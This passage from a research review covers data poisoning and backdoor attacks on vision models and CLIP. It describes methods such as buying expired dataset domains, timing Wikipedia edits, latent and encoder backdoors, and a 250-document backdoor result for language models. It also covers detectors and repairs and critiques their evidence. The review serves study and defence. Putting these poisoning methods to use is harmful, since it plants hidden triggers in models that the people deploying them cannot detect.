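IO's description of poisoning covers hackers who corrupt training data to plant backdoors, damage performance or manipulate outcomes. A manager could reasonably apply it to many kinds of bad data, and IO counted managers' reports rather than investigated incidents. Of the 24 people who reported a circumvention in the 2022 survey, only two described poisoning. If the same proportion held for IO's respondents, its 26% would fall to about 2%. The questions in the two surveys differed, so this is only an illustration,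 but it shows why a count of positive answers is weak evidence without descriptions. IO also has a commercial interest in a high number, much like the spam-filter makers whose opinions on poisoning John Graham-Cumming compared in 2006.

### Documented incidents

In the best-known case involving images, people who searched Google Images for "Jewish baby strollers" in September 2020 saw rows of portable ovens, an antisemitic allusion to the Holocaust. Cinà and colleagues list this as real-world poisoning and attribute it to extremists who submitted mislabelled pictures.

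According to JTA's *A Google search for ‘Jewish baby strollers’ yields anti-Semitic images*, researchers found 2017 posts on the message board 4chan that deliberately paired anti-Semitic images with the phrase "Jewish baby strollers". They could not tell at the time whether a coordinated campaign had caused the search results or a meme had simply spread. Google said its image search largely matched queries to the words beside a picture. Because no such product exists, the closest matches were hateful pages.

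Search Engine Roundtable reported that Bing and DuckDuckGo were also criticised for offensive results, which fits text matching better than a fault in one company's trained model. *Google Pledges to Return ‘More Helpful’ Results* (Kerstein, 2020) reported that by that Sunday most of the pictures came from news articles about the controversy. Misleading text beside pictures affected what people saw, but none of these reports shows that a classifier had learned from it.

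The table separates this case and others by the evidence for them.

| Case | Evidence | Backdoor in a deployed vision classifier? |
|---|---|---|
| Tay, Gmail's spam filter and VirusTotal | Documented attacks through data that users sent in | No, none classified images |
| Google's image search | Documented manipulation of results, with no proof of coordination | No trained classifier shown |
| Labelling staff at a partner firm | One anonymous survey reply | No backdoor reported, and type of data unknown |
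| ByteDance's intern | Company confirmed the interference but disputed rumours about the damage | No |
| Stop sign with a yellow note | Researchers' demonstration | No, the researchers trained the network |
| Otter labelled as a Labrador by Google's AutoML | Researchers' demonstration on a commercial service | No, the researchers supplied the poisoned data |
| IO's 26% | Survey answers | Unknown |

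None of these is a confirmed backdoor in a vision classifier deployed by a company. Attackers may rarely have the access they need. Grosse and colleagues found that only a small share of projects in their 2023 survey were exposed, and they suggest this helps explain why so few incidents are known.

Companies may also fail to notice or report attacks. The 2023 survey asked participants how likely they were to notice an attack, on a scale from 1 to 100, but the answers clustered around 50 and the researchers discarded the question as uninformative. *When Your AI Becomes a Target* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) assembled a database of 32 AI security incidents and found that public accounts left out crucial information about the company and its system. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2024) adds that there are no practical standards for reporting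 such incidents.

According to *AI Security Priorities* (July 2026), responders still have no clear way to detect attacks on a model's integrity or trace them to an attacker. Ordinary accuracy tests don't reveal a backdoor either, so the lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that no company is using a backdoored classifier.

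## Poisoned images from the web, 2021–2026

A company that takes all its own photographs may still depend on images from the web if it fine-tunes a third party's model, as nearly half of the projects in the 2023 survey did. Some of the most widely used encoders were trained on hundreds of millions of captioned web images, too many for anyone to check.

### Learning from pictures and captions

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, is the best-known encoder of this kind. OpenAI trained it on 400 million pictures paired with captions instead of class labels. One of its two networks turns a picture into a list of features, and the other turns a caption into a list of the same length. Contrastive training moves each picture's features closer to those of its own caption and further from those of the other captions in the batch.

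Let s_ij be the cosine similarity between the features of picture i and caption j. The loss for picture i is

−ln( exp(τ · s_ii) / Σⱼ exp(τ · s_ij) )

where τ sets how much a difference in similarity counts. Suppose τ is 10 and a batch has three pairs. If a photograph of a cat has a similarity of 0.5 to its own caption and 0.2 and 0.1 to the other two, the fraction is 0.94 and the loss is 0.07. If its similarity to its own caption were only 0.2, the loss would be 0.86, and training would move the two closer together. The program also compares each caption with all the pictures in the same way, and it adjusts both networks.

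The finished model can classify pictures without further training, which researchers call zero-shot classification. The user writes a short description of each class, such as "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a dog", and the program picks the description whose features are most similar to the picture's. A company can instead keep only the picture network and train a small classifier on its features, as the factory might do with its metal parts.

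Nobody compares the captions with the pictures before training, so an attacker doesn't need to make a poisoned pair look right.

### Three pictures in three million

*Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (Carlini and Terzis, 2021) was the first paper to test poisoning on models like CLIP. Carlini and Terzis trained their own copies of CLIP on Conceptual Captions, a dataset of 3 million captioned web images, and on 15 million captioned images from a second dataset, YFCC.

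In the targeted attack, the attacker wants the model to classify one photograph as, for example, "basketball". He searches the dataset for captions that contain the word and adds several copies of the photograph, each with a different one of these captions. Software that removes exact duplicates won't stop him, because he can add a little random noise to each copy.

The attacker has to vary the captions because the model can fit a false pair in two ways. It can move the photograph's features towards the caption's, as the attacker intends, or move the caption's features towards the photograph's. When the photograph is paired with many different captions about basketball, moving its features is easier than moving those of all the captions.

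To plant the backdoor, the attacker adds a checkerboard patch to many different pictures and gives them captions about the target class. The patch measured 16 × 16 pixels, about half a percent of the area of a 224 × 224 picture.

| Attack | Pairs in dataset | Poisoned pairs | Poison rate | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted | 3 million | 3 | 0.0001% | 40% |
| Targeted | 15 million | 15 | 0.0001% | 20% |
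| Backdoor | 3 million | 300 | 0.01% | 50% |

These rates are for zero-shot classification among the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. For the targeted attack, Carlini and Terzis trained 32 models and counted how many gave the chosen class, so the 40% has a sampling error of roughly nine percentage points. To test the backdoor, they trained 32 models for each poison rate, because a model could hold only one backdoor at a time. No model's clean accuracy fell by a statistically significant amount.

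A company that trains its own small classifier on a poisoned model's features may still be vulnerable. The targeted attack worked on such classifiers whenever it worked on the zero-shot model, but some backdoors that worked on the zero-shot model failed on the classifiers. Carlini and Terzis left explaining this difference to later work.

Training 32 models for every setting would have taken too much computation in further experiments, so the researchers switched to a measure that needed less. They compared the features of pairs of unrelated pictures, which normally have a similarity of about 0.1. When both pictures carried the patch, their similarity in a backdoored model was 0.78, about five standard deviations higher. A model is more likely to put two pictures in the same class when their features are more similar, so this score indicates how strong the backdoor is without directly counting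 successful attacks.

By this measure, larger models were easier to attack. Backdoors failed in every model with 1 million parameters, worked in some with 5 million, and scored above five standard deviations in every model with 30 million. With 75 poisoned pictures, the patch had to be in the same corner each time, but with more than 300, random positions produced a much stronger backdoor, which also worked wherever the attacker later put the patch.

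### Buying an expired domain

Carlini and Terzis (2021) assumed that an attacker could add chosen image-caption pairs to the dataset. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues examined how an attacker could do this and how much it would cost to buy expired domains on a dataset's URL list.

Maintainers often publish large image datasets as lists of web addresses with captions, because storing the pictures would be expensive and could raise privacy and copyright problems. Anyone who buys an expired domain on such a list controls the pictures that domain supplies to every later download, and doesn't need to know who will download the dataset or when.

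In May and August 2022, Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in ten datasets, each time from two data centres. They counted a domain as expired if all four lookups failed, checked which expired domains were for sale, and sorted those by price per image. In LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million images, an attacker could have bought control of 0.01% of the images, or about 40,000, for $60 a year. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.05%, or about 200,000.

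Older lists had a larger share of their images on expired domains. The share was 6.5% in PubFig, a dataset of celebrity faces from 2010, compared with 0.7% in LAION-400M. But new lists were vulnerable too. Collecting COYO-700M took nearly a year, and on the day of its release, 0.1% of its images were on expired domains that cost less than $1,000 in total.

An attack of this kind matters only if people still download the pictures, so the researchers bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests. Their server answered every request with "not found", so they poisoned nothing. They counted a visitor as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90% of that dataset's addresses on their domains, including at least one on each of the six, and if those addresses made up at least half of its requests to the domains. Conceptual Captions had at least 29 downloads a month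 and LAION-400M at least ten. In total, the researchers counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned, but the paper gives the period as six months in one place and twelve in another.

The captions are part of the published list, so this attacker controls only the pictures. However, the attacker can choose domains whose captions already mention the target class. Carlini and colleagues tested this by replacing 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and training a CLIP model on it. The captions belonged to ten ImageNet classes, and the model assigned a chosen photograph to the attacker's class 60% of the time. Attempts to make a safety filter classify a harmless picture as unsafe succeeded more than 90% of the time. The 60% figure is rough because they trained only one model for that test. The paper doesn't report results for fewer images.

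They also looked for signs that somebody had already used the method by searching for domains that had changed owners and now served different pictures. They found one such domain in Conceptual Captions and none in LAION-400M. The domain's new owner served an advertisement at every address.

### What a hash can check

The researchers recommended that maintainers publish a cryptographic hash of every picture. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents. Changing a single pixel produces a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same one. The user's software computes the hash of each file it downloads and discards the file if the hash doesn't match the published one. This keeps pictures substituted by a new owner of the domain out of the dataset.

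After Carlini and colleagues contacted them, maintainers added hashes to six datasets: LAION-400M, three larger LAION lists, Conceptual Captions and its 12-million-image successor. The researchers also added an optional hash check to img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the requests to their domains. Three datasets released after the first version of the paper had no hashes.

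That was the position in 2023, and the paper doesn't report how many users turned the check on, so it can't show how well protected downloads are in 2026. PubFig and FaceScrub, another collection of faces, already had hashes, but of the six most popular download scripts for each, only one checked them.

A matching hash also doesn't show that the original picture was harmless. If an attacker puts a poisoned picture and its caption on his own website before the maintainers collect their data, they compute the hash from the poisoned file, and every later download passes the check. Hashes therefore don't stop the attacker in Carlini and Terzis's paper if he publishes his pairs early enough. However, he has to guess which websites the maintainers will visit, whereas the buyer of an expired domain can read the list first.

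An attacker can avoid the guessing by targeting Wikipedia, which publishes copies of the whole encyclopedia on a regular schedule. The copying program goes through the articles in a predictable order, and Carlini and colleagues could usually predict to within about half an hour when it would reach a given article. If an attacker edited the article just before then, the copy would keep the edit even if volunteers undid it minutes later. They estimated that this could work for 6.5% of English articles, ignoring obstacles such as limits on how fast one person can edit. Checking the copy against its hash would not reveal the edit, because the hash would be computed from the poisoned version. Waiting a day before finalising each copy would help more. Of the edits that editors eventually undo, they reverse about 50% within five minutes and 90% within a day. The estimate matters mainly for language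 models, although some image datasets also take many pictures from Wikipedia.

Checking hashes also rejects pictures that have changed harmlessly, such as when a website compresses them again, crops them or uploads sharper versions. Of the 3.3 million pictures that Conceptual Captions listed in 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million had the same hash. A user who required matching hashes would lose 1.8 million available pictures and keep a third of the original dataset.

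A perceptual hash, which stays the same when a picture changes only slightly, would reject far fewer. But an attacker can alter a poisoned picture until its perceptual hash matches the original's, so Carlini and colleagues don't consider it a meaningful protection. They also mention accepting a picture and caption only if the pair appears on many websites, which would force the attacker to control more of them. A company that stores its own copy of a dataset avoids later substitutions, and records of where each picture came from help it trace any it suspects.

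### Repairing the model or the picture

Researchers have also tried to limit the damage after poisoned pairs get into the data. During training, one method, RoCLIP, sometimes replaces a picture's own caption with the caption most similar to the picture from a random pool. A photograph of a cat with a false caption about basketball would then often be paired with a caption about cats, as long as the model still recognised the cat.

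CleanCLIP trains the model further after the poisoning, using strongly altered versions of the training pictures to weaken the link between the trigger and the target caption. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP*, compared it with their own defence, CLIPGUARD, which leaves the model alone and repairs each incoming picture. CLIPGUARD resembles TRIM, which the same researchers designed, but it looks for changes in CLIP's features instead of the classifier's answer:

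1. Compute the features e₀ of the incoming picture. Divide it into a grid, cover one square at a time, and compute the features eᵢ of each covered version.
2. Select the squares for which the shift ‖eᵢ − e₀‖ is large, and use a segmentation model to find separate regions inside them.
3. Fill in each region with plausible content and compute αΔe + βΔs. Here Δe is how far the features move, Δs is how much the picture's similarity to its best-matching class descriptions falls, and α and β are fixed weights.
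4. If the total exceeds a threshold, treat the region as a trigger and keep the filled-in version.

Covering a small trigger should move the features a long way, because the trigger alone pulls them towards the target class.

The table shows results for STL-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Each cell gives the attack success rate, then clean accuracy. BadCLIP is an attack designed for CLIP.

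| Attack | No defence | CleanCLIP | CLIPGUARD |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 98.2% / 91.1% | 16.9% / 81.1% | 2.9% / 86.3% |
| Blended | 97.3% / 90.6% | 31.2% / 79.2% | 6.2% / 84.3% |
| "Physical" | 99.5% / 89.3% | 72.8% / 86.4% | 2.7% / 83.1% |
| Label-consistent | 98.7% / 89.1% | 79.0% / 80.9% | 1.1% / 82.0% |
| BadCLIP | 98.2% / 88.6% | 53.4% / 81.6% | 3.3% / 81.7% |

CleanCLIP considerably weakened the simplest backdoor, but others still worked on more than half of the triggered images, though these figures come from researchers with a competing method. CLIPGUARD did much better against every attack but lowered clean accuracy by five to seven percentage points. The abstract's attack success rate of "as low as 1.05%" and clean accuracy of "up to 86.34%" come from different tests, the first from the label-consistent attack and the second from BadNets.

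The tests also differ from web poisoning. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy fine-tuned a CLIP encoder on small datasets in which 10% of the pictures were poisoned, 1,000 times the share in Carlini and Terzis's backdoor. The lowest share they tried was 5%. A backdoor from a few hundred poisoned pairs among millions might affect the features less sharply, and the grid might then miss it.

The second dataset was Imagenette, which the paper calls ImageNet but is only a subset of ten classes chosen because they are easy to tell apart. On this dataset, CLIPGUARD reduced the average success rate of four attacks from 98% to 4%. Even without a defence, the models classified only 56% to 62% of clean pictures correctly, which is surprisingly low for such an easy task. The paper also gives two accuracies on clean pictures, 52.4% and 58.4%, for what appears to be the same test of CLIPGUARD against the "physical"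 attack.

CLIPGUARD works without the model's weights or any clean pictures, but it needs the features, which some commercial services may not reveal. One of its thresholds depends on the dataset and may be hard for a company without trusted pictures to set. The researchers did not test it against an adaptive attacker, who could spread a faint trigger across the whole picture so that no single square mattered much.

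With an 8 × 8 grid, CLIPGUARD took 0.16 seconds per picture on STL-10 and 0.95 seconds on Imagenette. At the slower speed, the factory would need about 2.6 hours to check 10,000 parts, compared with more than 19 hours for TRIM. Like TRIM, CLIPGUARD could mistake a crack for a trigger.

Other researchers have tested CLIP defences on models that learned the backdoor during their original training. *Robust Defense Strategies for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) trained its models from scratch on the 3 million pairs of Conceptual Captions, with a visible patch as the trigger and "umbrella" as the target class. Training from scratch is closer to web poisoning, although the dataset is less than 1% the size of CLIP's.

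### Do 250 poisoned examples suffice?

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., October 2025) reported that 250 poisoned documents could plant a backdoor in every language model tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the larger models were trained on proportionally more text. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. One hundred poisoned documents were not enough to plant it. For the largest model, 250 documents were only 0.00016% of the training text.

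If the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, adding clean data doesn't dilute the attack, and a larger dataset gives the attacker more places to insert poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned finished models on between 1,000 and 100,000 clean examples. They caution that they tested only a few simple behaviours and did not check whether the backdoors would survive the safety training that companies normally add. Further training on clean text slowly weakened one of the backdoors. A later study of language models, *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026), found that sensitivity to poison also depends on the model's size and how far training has progressed.

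All of this evidence is about text. There appears to be no dedicated replication for image models, but Carlini and Terzis had run a similar experiment on CLIP four years earlier. They put 300 poisoned pictures in datasets ranging from 50,000 to 3 million pairs. The backdoor was about equally strong at every size, as measured by the similarity score over eight models per size. With 75 poisoned pictures, it was equally strong in the smaller datasets but weaker at 2 and 3 million pairs. The minimum number of poisoned pictures needed therefore rose somewhat with the size of the dataset.

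Their targeted attack fits the pattern of a constant number of poisoned pairs less well. Fifteen poisoned pairs among 15 million succeeded half as often as three among 3 million. The two datasets came from different sources, so size may not explain the difference. *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025), which poisons captions instead of pictures, also needed more poisoned pairs on YFCC than on Conceptual Captions. It suggests that YFCC's noisier captions make false associations harder to learn. On each dataset, success rose quickly once there were enough poisoned pairs and then levelled off.

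For ordinary classifiers trained on labelled pictures, the evidence is mixed. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020) kept 1% of its CIFAR-10 training set poisoned while increasing the set from 500 pictures to 50,000, so the number of poisoned pictures grew from five to 500. Some attacks became weaker, which shouldn't have happened if only the number mattered. The number needed also depends heavily on the attack, since Narcissus worked on the full CIFAR-10 dataset with 25 poisoned pictures. The factory therefore can't treat 250 as a safe limit or assume that 250 dotted pictures would plant a backdoor.

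## Backdoors inherited from downloaded vision models, 2019–2026

The factory could take all 100,000 pictures itself, check every label and still deploy a backdoored classifier, because the encoder it downloaded might already contain the backdoor. The attacker publishes his network before the customer's classes exist, which makes it hard to target one of them. In the BadNets experiment with Swedish signs, the trigger still caused mistakes after the customer retrained the network, but it no longer led to a class the attacker had chosen.

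### A trigger without a class

*Regula Sub-rosa* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2019) describes a latent backdoor, which ties the trigger to features instead of a label so that it can survive when a customer replaces the downloaded network's last layer. The customer trains only the new layer or the last few, leaving the earlier ones frozen. Tutorials from Google and Facebook suggested training only the last layer.

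Suppose the encoder's publisher wants parts with a certain mark to pass as sound. He needs a few photographs of sound parts, which don't have to come from the factory. He changes the weights of the layers that will stay frozen until any picture with the mark has nearly the same features as a photograph of a sound part. If his network recognises only animals and vehicles, nobody can test it on a class called "sound". When the factory trains a new last layer on its clean pictures, that layer learns that these features mean "sound", so it also classifies a cracked part with the mark as sound.

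Yao and colleagues tested four tasks. In each one, the target class was missing from the downloaded network.

| Customer's task | Attack success, 3 to 50 pictures of the target | Attack success, one picture | Clean accuracy, poisoned download | Clean accuracy, clean download |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits 5–9 | 96.6% | 46.6% | 97.3% | 96.0% |
| American traffic signs | 100% | 70.1% | 85.6% | 84.7% |
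| Faces | 100% | 92.4% | 91.8% | 97.4% |
| Irises | 100% | 78.6% | 90.8% | 90.4% |

The paper describes the accuracies as comparable, but the face network's accuracy fell by more than five percentage points. The trigger was a square with a specially computed pattern. Squares with random patterns succeeded less than 20% of the time on traffic signs, so an attacker using this method couldn't rely on a plain blue dot.

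An attacker can plant triggers for several classes in a model and wait to see which of those classes a customer adds. In a test with politicians' faces, the attack's success rate stayed close to 100% with up to three target classes and fell to 60% with nine.

The backdoor works only if the customer keeps certain layers frozen. In the face network, Yao and colleagues planted it at the 14th of 16 layers. When the customer also trained any earlier layer, the attack success rate dropped to 0%. An attacker can plant the backdoor earlier, but in these tests that made it much less effective. The attacker can also include instructions on which layers to freeze. A customer who ignores them needs enough pictures, because training many layers on a small dataset lowers accuracy. The factory had 100,000 pictures, so it could train the extra layers more easily than most customers.

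### One picture from the web

Jia, Liu and Gong (2021), in *BadEncoder*, applied the idea to encoders trained without class labels, including CLIP. Carlini and Terzis had poisoned CLIP's training data, whereas this attacker edits a finished encoder and republishes it. He needs some unlabelled pictures and at least one reference picture of the target class, which he can find on the web. If f is the clean encoder, f′ the edited one and r the reference picture, he wants three things:

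- f′(x with the trigger) should be close to f′(r), so that every picture with the trigger resembles the reference picture.
- f′(r) should be close to f(r), so that the customer's classifier still recognises the reference picture.
- f′(x) should be close to f(x), so that ordinary pictures keep their features.

In one test, the attack succeeded 99.7% of the time when all three conditions were met and 59% without the second. Without the third, clean accuracy fell from 76% to 50%, and the backdoor also failed because the classifier no longer recognised the reference picture.

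The customer in these experiments trained a small classifier on the encoder's features. With encoders the researchers trained themselves, the attack succeeded 95% to 99.7% of the time. The success rate was at least 98.9% with an ImageNet encoder released by Google and 99.3% with CLIP. Accuracy on clean images usually changed by less than one percentage point. Some results for CLIP without further training are weak evidence of the attack's effect, however. On photographs of house numbers, the clean model was right only 12% of the time and already gave the attacker's class for 54% of pictures with the trigger.

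Whether the attack works can depend on the reference picture. Jia and colleagues tried three photographs of trucks, which gave success rates of 99.7%, 11.6% and 0.2%. The customer's classifier misclassified the second and third photographs, so it didn't classify pictures that resembled them as trucks either. Using all three photographs together gave a success rate of 99.2%, which helps an attacker who can't see the customer's classifier.

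The customer never changed the encoder in these tests, so the high success rates show only that the backdoor survives training a new classifier. They do not show whether it survives fine-tuning of the encoder.

### Customising a network with a border of pixels

A customer can also adapt a network without changing any of its weights. In visual prompt learning, the customer trains only a small pattern of pixels, called a prompt, which software adds to every picture. A fixed list matches some of the network's original classes to the customer's classes. At the factory, "goldfish" might stand for "cracked" and "ostrich" for "sound". Training would then adjust a border around the picture until the network classified cracked parts as goldfish.

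Yang, Wen and colleagues (*BadBone*, 2026) designed a backdoor meant to respond only when a picture has both the trigger and a trained prompt. The attacker prepares it by training prompts on pictures similar to the customer's. The customer later trains a different prompt on clean pictures. The table gives results for ResNet-50, a standard network trained on ImageNet, with a small white square as the trigger.

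| Customer's pictures | Attack success, clean network | Attack success, backdoored network | Clean accuracy, clean network | Clean accuracy, backdoored network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 12.4% | 98.7% | 51.6% | 91.0% |
| House numbers | 23.0% | 99.2% | 57.9% | 93.2% |
| Satellite images | 10.7% | 96.9% | 75.7% | 95.5% |

The backdoored network was much better at the customer's task because the attacker had already trained it on similar pictures. A customer who adapted two downloads and compared their accuracy would choose the poisoned one. However, its ImageNet accuracy had fallen from 76% to 72%, so checking it against the published figure would have given some warning.

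The evidence that the backdoor is inactive before adaptation is weaker than it looks, because the figures for the backdoored networks in Yang and colleagues' test may be wrong. They report that the trigger alone produced the target class 0.10% of the time, the same as in a clean network. They also report that the clean and backdoored versions of ResNet-50 both misclassified 24.16% of ImageNet pictures with the trigger. But the backdoored version misclassified about 28% of ordinary ImageNet pictures, and adding the trigger, a white square, shouldn't have made it more accurate.

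The attacker has to know roughly what the customer will do. When he prepared the backdoor with a different collection of everyday photographs, the attack on CIFAR-10 still succeeded 97.6% of the time, but the network was no longer more accurate on clean pictures than one without a backdoor. When he used photographs of faces, the attack succeeded 79% of the time, but the adapted network was right on only 11.5% of clean pictures, barely above chance for ten classes, so no customer would deploy it. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that the attack may work less well if the customer doesn't use the provider's list for matching classes.

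According to Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model*, the scanners missed the backdoor because they examined the model before the customer adapted it. That isn't how Yang and colleagues describe their tests of three detectors. They ran Neural Cleanse, ABS and MNTD on the adapted model, with the prompt in place:

- Neural Cleanse gave the six backdoored models scores between 1.03 and 1.45, below its threshold of 2.
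- ABS, which looks for neurons that can force one answer, rated all six clean.
- MNTD uses classifiers trained on examples of clean and backdoored networks. At least 98% of these classifiers flagged each of the two models built on a network called BiT, but no more than 40% flagged any of the other four.

Yang and colleagues attribute the misses to the backdoor staying inactive until prompt and trigger occur together. This can't fully explain the misses in tests where the prompt was present. A company that scanned its model only after adapting it would also have missed most of these backdoors. Help Net Security reports that security researchers have no record of the attack in deployed systems.

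### Surviving the retraining of every layer

Customers could erase the latent backdoors of 2019 by training the model's earlier layers. *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack on customers who fine-tune the whole network. The attacker fine-tunes several copies of the model and looks for a trigger that still works on them. He trains the encoder on the backdoor together with a task like the customer's, then suppresses the encoder's response to the trigger before publication.

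In the main test, the customer fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on clean satellite images in 45 classes. Fine-tuning raised the attack success rate from 0.01% to 87%, and the fine-tuned network had a clean accuracy of 93%. The best of four earlier attacks reached 22%, and the latent backdoor reached 2%. Before fine-tuning, the network classified 2% of the satellite images correctly, about chance for 45 classes, so a customer could hardly have tested it on this task, with or without the trigger.

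Jin and colleagues found that the backdoor survived better when the encoder had learned the ordinary task well during poisoning (a correlation of 0.54). They think learning the task places the backdoor among features that the customer's fine-tuning also needs, so fine-tuning is less likely to overwrite it. But learning the task isn't enough by itself, since one earlier attack reached 68% accuracy on the task during poisoning and succeeded only 12% of the time after fine-tuning.

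The researchers also tested the attack for customers whose satellite images came from a different collection. It succeeded 94% of the time with ResNet-50, 61% with CLIP and 56% with DINOv2, another widely used encoder. These rates include pictures that already belonged to the target class. When they counted only pictures that the trigger had switched to that class, the rates fell to 87%, 49% and 40%.

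The stricter count matters even more when there are few classes. On microscope images with two classes, "tumour" and "no tumour", the latent backdoor appeared to succeed 57% of the time with ResNet-50, but by the stricter count the trigger switched only 1.9% of the tumour images to "no tumour".

Poison-then-Hide fails when the customer's pictures differ too much from the attacker's, even if the classes are the same. An attacker who had prepared for photographs of house numbers could make the network classify 45% of them as his target. When the customer fine-tuned the network on handwritten digits instead, the rate was 0.04%. The backdoor can also disappear if the customer's training data includes most of the pictures the attacker poisoned, with their correct labels.

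An attacker would therefore need to predict that somebody will inspect metal parts, and would also need similar photographs, which are scarce outside the factory and its suppliers. Companies that classify satellite images or faces are easier targets because there are large public collections of such pictures.

### Inspecting a model without its training data

A customer who downloads a trained model gets its weights but usually not its training images. Researchers faced a similar problem in TrojAI, a programme that the US research agency IARPA ran with NIST. They received collections of trained models, some with backdoors, and were asked to write software that could identify the backdoored ones.

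One approach uses no pictures at all. Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, present DFBScanner, which reads only the weights of the last layer. That layer gives class i the score

wᵢ · f(x) + bᵢ

where f(x) is the picture's list of features, wᵢ the weights for class i and bᵢ a fixed number added to its score. The network chooses the class with the highest score. If a trigger changes the features by δ, it raises the target class's score relative to another class j by

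(w_t − w_j) · δ

Suppose "cracked" scores 4 points higher than "sound" on a picture of a cracked part, and adding a blue dot raises a single feature by 2. The dot can change the result to "sound" only if the weight of that feature for "sound" exceeds its weight for "cracked" by more than 2. Training on poisoned pictures therefore tends to increase some of the target class's weights, or the fixed number added to its score. DFBScanner combines several measures of these numbers for each class, compares the result with normal values for clean networks, and flags the most suspicious class.

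Yu and colleagues tested DFBScanner on more than 5,000 backdoored models, covering 12 network designs and 20 types of trigger. It detected 97.17% of them and wrongly flagged 0.95% of clean models. The best competing method that needed no data detected 64%. DFBScanner takes about a millisecond per model on an ordinary processor, while Yu and colleagues say Neural Cleanse would need more than eight days for a model with 250 classes.

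At this speed, a model-sharing website could scan every upload. If ten of its 10,000 models had backdoors, the scanner would, at these rates, flag about ten backdoored models and about 95 clean ones. Checking those roughly 105 models by slower methods would be manageable.

The factory can't learn much about an inherited backdoor from these figures. With a latent backdoor or BadEncoder, the trigger gives a cracked part the features of a sound one before the last layer runs. The factory trains that layer on clean pictures, so its weights need not be unusual. In the downloaded model, the layer is either missing or was trained for other classes.

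Other detectors examine the encoder itself. Jia and colleagues adapted MNTD to encoders and tested it on three clean and three backdoored ones. Its average accuracy was 52%, about the same as guessing. DECREE tries to reconstruct a trigger from an encoder's features without using classes. Jin and colleagues ran it on five of their ResNet-50 encoders before and after fine-tuning, and it found none of the backdoors.

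CLIP-Inspector, a detector published in June 2026, did much better on the same attack. It uses pictures unrelated to the customer's task to search for a trigger, so it doesn't need the training data. After Jin and colleagues adapted it to their experiment, it flagged all five of their backdoored CLIP models. Repairing the models with the reconstructed trigger reduced the attack success rate to 2.15% and left clean accuracy at 95%. However, five models are a small sample, and the paper's main text doesn't report how often the detector flagged clean ones. The detector works only on CLIP, so it wouldn't help a company that had downloaded a ResNet-50.

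### Scanning at download and after adaptation

A customer can scan a downloaded model for backdoors that affect its existing classes, but not for those that target a class the customer hasn't added yet. Neural Cleanse, for example, can search for a trigger only if the model already has the target class. Yao and colleagues could therefore run it only on the customer's finished network, where it reconstructed a pattern quite unlike the real trigger.

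After adapting the model, the factory can use its own ten classes and clean pictures to search for a backdoor in the exact network that will inspect its parts, but it may still miss one. Neural Cleanse flagged one of Jin and colleagues' five fine-tuned ResNet-50 models, but the real target class wasn't among the five classes it ranked as most suspicious.

A repair also has to be tested again after any later training. Jin and colleagues applied two repair methods, fine-pruning and MIMIC, to their ResNet-50 models, either before or after the customer's fine-tuning on satellite images. Fine-pruning removes neurons that stay inactive on clean pictures. MIMIC trains a new encoder to imitate the useful features of the suspect one, with the help of a clean encoder. The researchers then trained the repaired models on clean pictures and measured the attack again.

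| Repair | Attack success right after the repair | Attack success after further training |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-pruning, before adaptation | 0.2% | 60% |
| Fine-pruning, after adaptation | 20% | 48% |
| MIMIC, before adaptation | 0.3% | 20% |
| MIMIC, after adaptation | 0.3% | 7% |

The 0.2% success rate after fine-pruning is almost useless for judging the repair, because the hidden backdoor succeeded only 0.01% of the time beforehand. Fine-pruning the adapted model lowered its clean accuracy from 93% to 62%. Further training restored the accuracy but also much of the backdoor. MIMIC worked best on the adapted model, but these results required an encoder known to be clean. When a pruned copy of the suspect encoder was used instead, the attack success rate rose to 25% after further training.

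If a factory retrains its classifier every month on new customer photographs, a backdoor scan of January's version doesn't cover February's, because each training run can change how the network responds to a trigger, even when all the new pictures are clean.

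## How defences hold up in independent tests and in theory, 2021–2026

Most published success rates come from researchers who tested their own attack or defence on data, networks and settings they chose. When others tested several methods under the same conditions, both attacks and defences often did worse than their developers had reported.

### Attacks under equal conditions

*Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* tested four attacks that leave the labels correct. Two were feature collision and the label-consistent backdoor. The third, convex polytope, surrounds the target image with poisoned ones in feature space. The fourth, the hidden-trigger backdoor, works like feature collision but aims at images with a trigger, which the poisoned images themselves don't show. The researchers repeated one main experiment from each original paper on CIFAR-10, with 100 trials each, and the attacks succeeded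 69% to 92% of the time. Then they changed one condition at a time:

- Randomly flipping and cropping the training images cut feature collision's success rate from 92% to 51% and convex polytope's from 88% to 19%.
- With ResNet-18 as the victim's network, the hidden-trigger backdoor fell from 69% to 18%.
- On network designs that the attacker had not used to craft the poison, feature collision, convex polytope and the hidden-trigger backdoor all succeeded less than 20% of the time.
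- When the researchers mirrored the target photograph, feature collision succeeded 7% of the time.

None of these changes was meant as a defence. Flipping and cropping are routine, and a real attacker often won't know the victim's network.

Some of the supposedly clean poison was also easy to see. Feature collision made one picture of a cat unrecognisable. Limiting the change in each colour value to 8 out of 255 weakened every attack.

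They then built a benchmark on CIFAR-10 with this limit and a 1% poison rate, and added two newer attacks, Bullseye Polytope and gradient matching. In the first two sets of results, the victim trained only the last layer, on top of an encoder trained on clean data.

| Attack | Last layer, network known to attacker | Last layer, other networks | Training from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
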